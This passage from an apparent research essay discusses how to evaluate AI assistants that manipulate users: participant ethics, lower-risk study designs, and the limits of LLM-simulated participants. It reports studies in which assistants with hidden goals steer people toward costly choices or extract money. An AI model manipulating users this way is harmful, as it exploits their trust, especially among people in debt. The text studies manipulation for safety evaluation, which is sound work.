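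### Should vulnerable people take part?

Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of principles by an American national commission, to explain why they avoided causing real harm. The report supports caution because its principle of respect for persons calls for protecting people with diminished autonomy. It also supports inclusion, because its principle of justice calls for distributing the burdens and benefits of research fairly, and a group that researchers always exclude gets no evidence about its own risks.

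The Belmont Report allows researchers to withhold information if the study truly requires it, if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and if there is an adequate plan for debriefing. The fund study meets the first condition because announcing the hidden goal would reveal it. It can largely meet the second by using imaginary investments and paying everyone the same bonus whatever they choose. But even if the risk is minimal for most people, it may be greater for someone who has just lost his savings to fraud and now learns that a chatbot has fooled him too.

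Excluding vulnerable people from an evaluation limits what it can show. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone with a health condition, and Akbulut and colleagues left the exploitation of vulnerable populations to future work. Shen and colleagues avoided extreme or high-stakes harms and acknowledge that their data may underestimate manipulation when more is at stake. Each decision is defensible, but together they produce evidence mostly about people who are coping reasonably well. A company could then call its assistant safe because it had little effect on the people it was least likely to harm.

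Excluding only people who can't give meaningful consent would be better than excluding everyone who might be vulnerable. Someone who has managed a large debt for years can understand the study and refuse to join, while someone in an acute crisis may not be able to. The fee for taking part should be modest, since a person who is behind on the rent would find a large one hard to turn down. The researchers should start with a few participants in debt and continue only if an independent ethics board sees no sign of lasting distress.

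Some designs carry less risk but answer weaker questions:

- *Imaginary payments.* Fan and colleagues told participants that no money would leave their accounts, and asked them to behave as if it would. In the group that had watched the video, 32.4% still agreed to pay the assistant that asked for money without a specific cause. People may be more generous with money they know they will keep.
- *Two equally good funds.* The assistant secretly promotes one of them, chosen at random. This measures influence without steering anyone towards a worse choice, but does not show who would resist a bad one.
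- *Somebody else's conversation.* People in debt read an exchange between a customer and a manipulative assistant, and say what the customer should do. This may overestimate their defences, since a trick is easier to spot when it is aimed at another person.

### Can simulated users take their place?

Having a language model play the user, such as a novice in debt, avoids exposing vulnerable people to harm, and 20,000 simulated conversations cost far less than 20,000 volunteers. But simulation is only useful for comparing groups if the simulated groups differ from one another as human groups do. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, describes the evidence as mixed, and most of the recent evidence on group differences is discouraging.

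Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, had three language models imitate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate messages. The language models predicted people's answers almost as accurately as standard regression models fitted to human data. But their estimates of how much the messages changed those answers were off by about 9 percentage points on average, twice the regression models' error. Across countries, accuracy on individual answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects (a correlation of 0.10). The errors in estimated effects were largest for actions, which the fund study measures. An error of 9 points is nearly as large as the 10-point effect in the sample-size calculation, and almost twice the 5-point difference between groups.

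These were small, fairly old models, but newer models and more personal information may not solve the problem. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" of real people from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between a person's answers and their twin's was 0.20. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from GPT-4.1.

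The twins' mistakes would be especially damaging in the fund study. The twins tended to show perfect knowledge on questions with correct answers, including some about fees and surcharges, so a simulated novice might spot the expensive fund at once. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes, which could hide the most susceptible individuals. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education and lower incomes. If simulated poor people resisted manipulation, a researcher could not tell whether real poor people would too, or whether the model was just worse at imitating them.

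Other studies find similar problems with simulated participants. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), real and simulated customers asked an AI agent to handle orders and returns. The agent's success rate with simulated customers differed from its rate with real ones by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Synthetic Participants in Video-Based Studies* (2026) found that two models' simulated reactions to videos differed between age groups when real reactions did not, and understated a real difference between men and women. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites earlier evidence that a model playing a member of a group tends to answer as outsiders expect that group to, so a simulated person in debt might behave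 like a stereotype of someone in debt.

There is less evidence about expertise and manipulation specifically. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites a study in which only one of the tested models reproduced the expected result that a question's framing affects economists less than laypeople. Fan and colleagues found a 32.4% success rate against people in their own study, and note that OpenAI reported rates of up to 57% when one AI model tried to get money out of another. The two tests differed in other ways, but the gap is a reason not to treat the 57% figure as an estimate of human susceptibility.

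Simulated users are still useful for preparing the study. *UnexpectedParrots* describes having models with different backgrounds answer a questionnaire to find questions that different groups may understand differently. In the fund study, researchers could also use simulated users to check whether the assistant pursues its hidden goal, gives dangerous advice or discloses its instructions. But these conversations are a poor guide to how often the assistant will manipulate real people. Akbulut and colleagues found that their model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with human ones.
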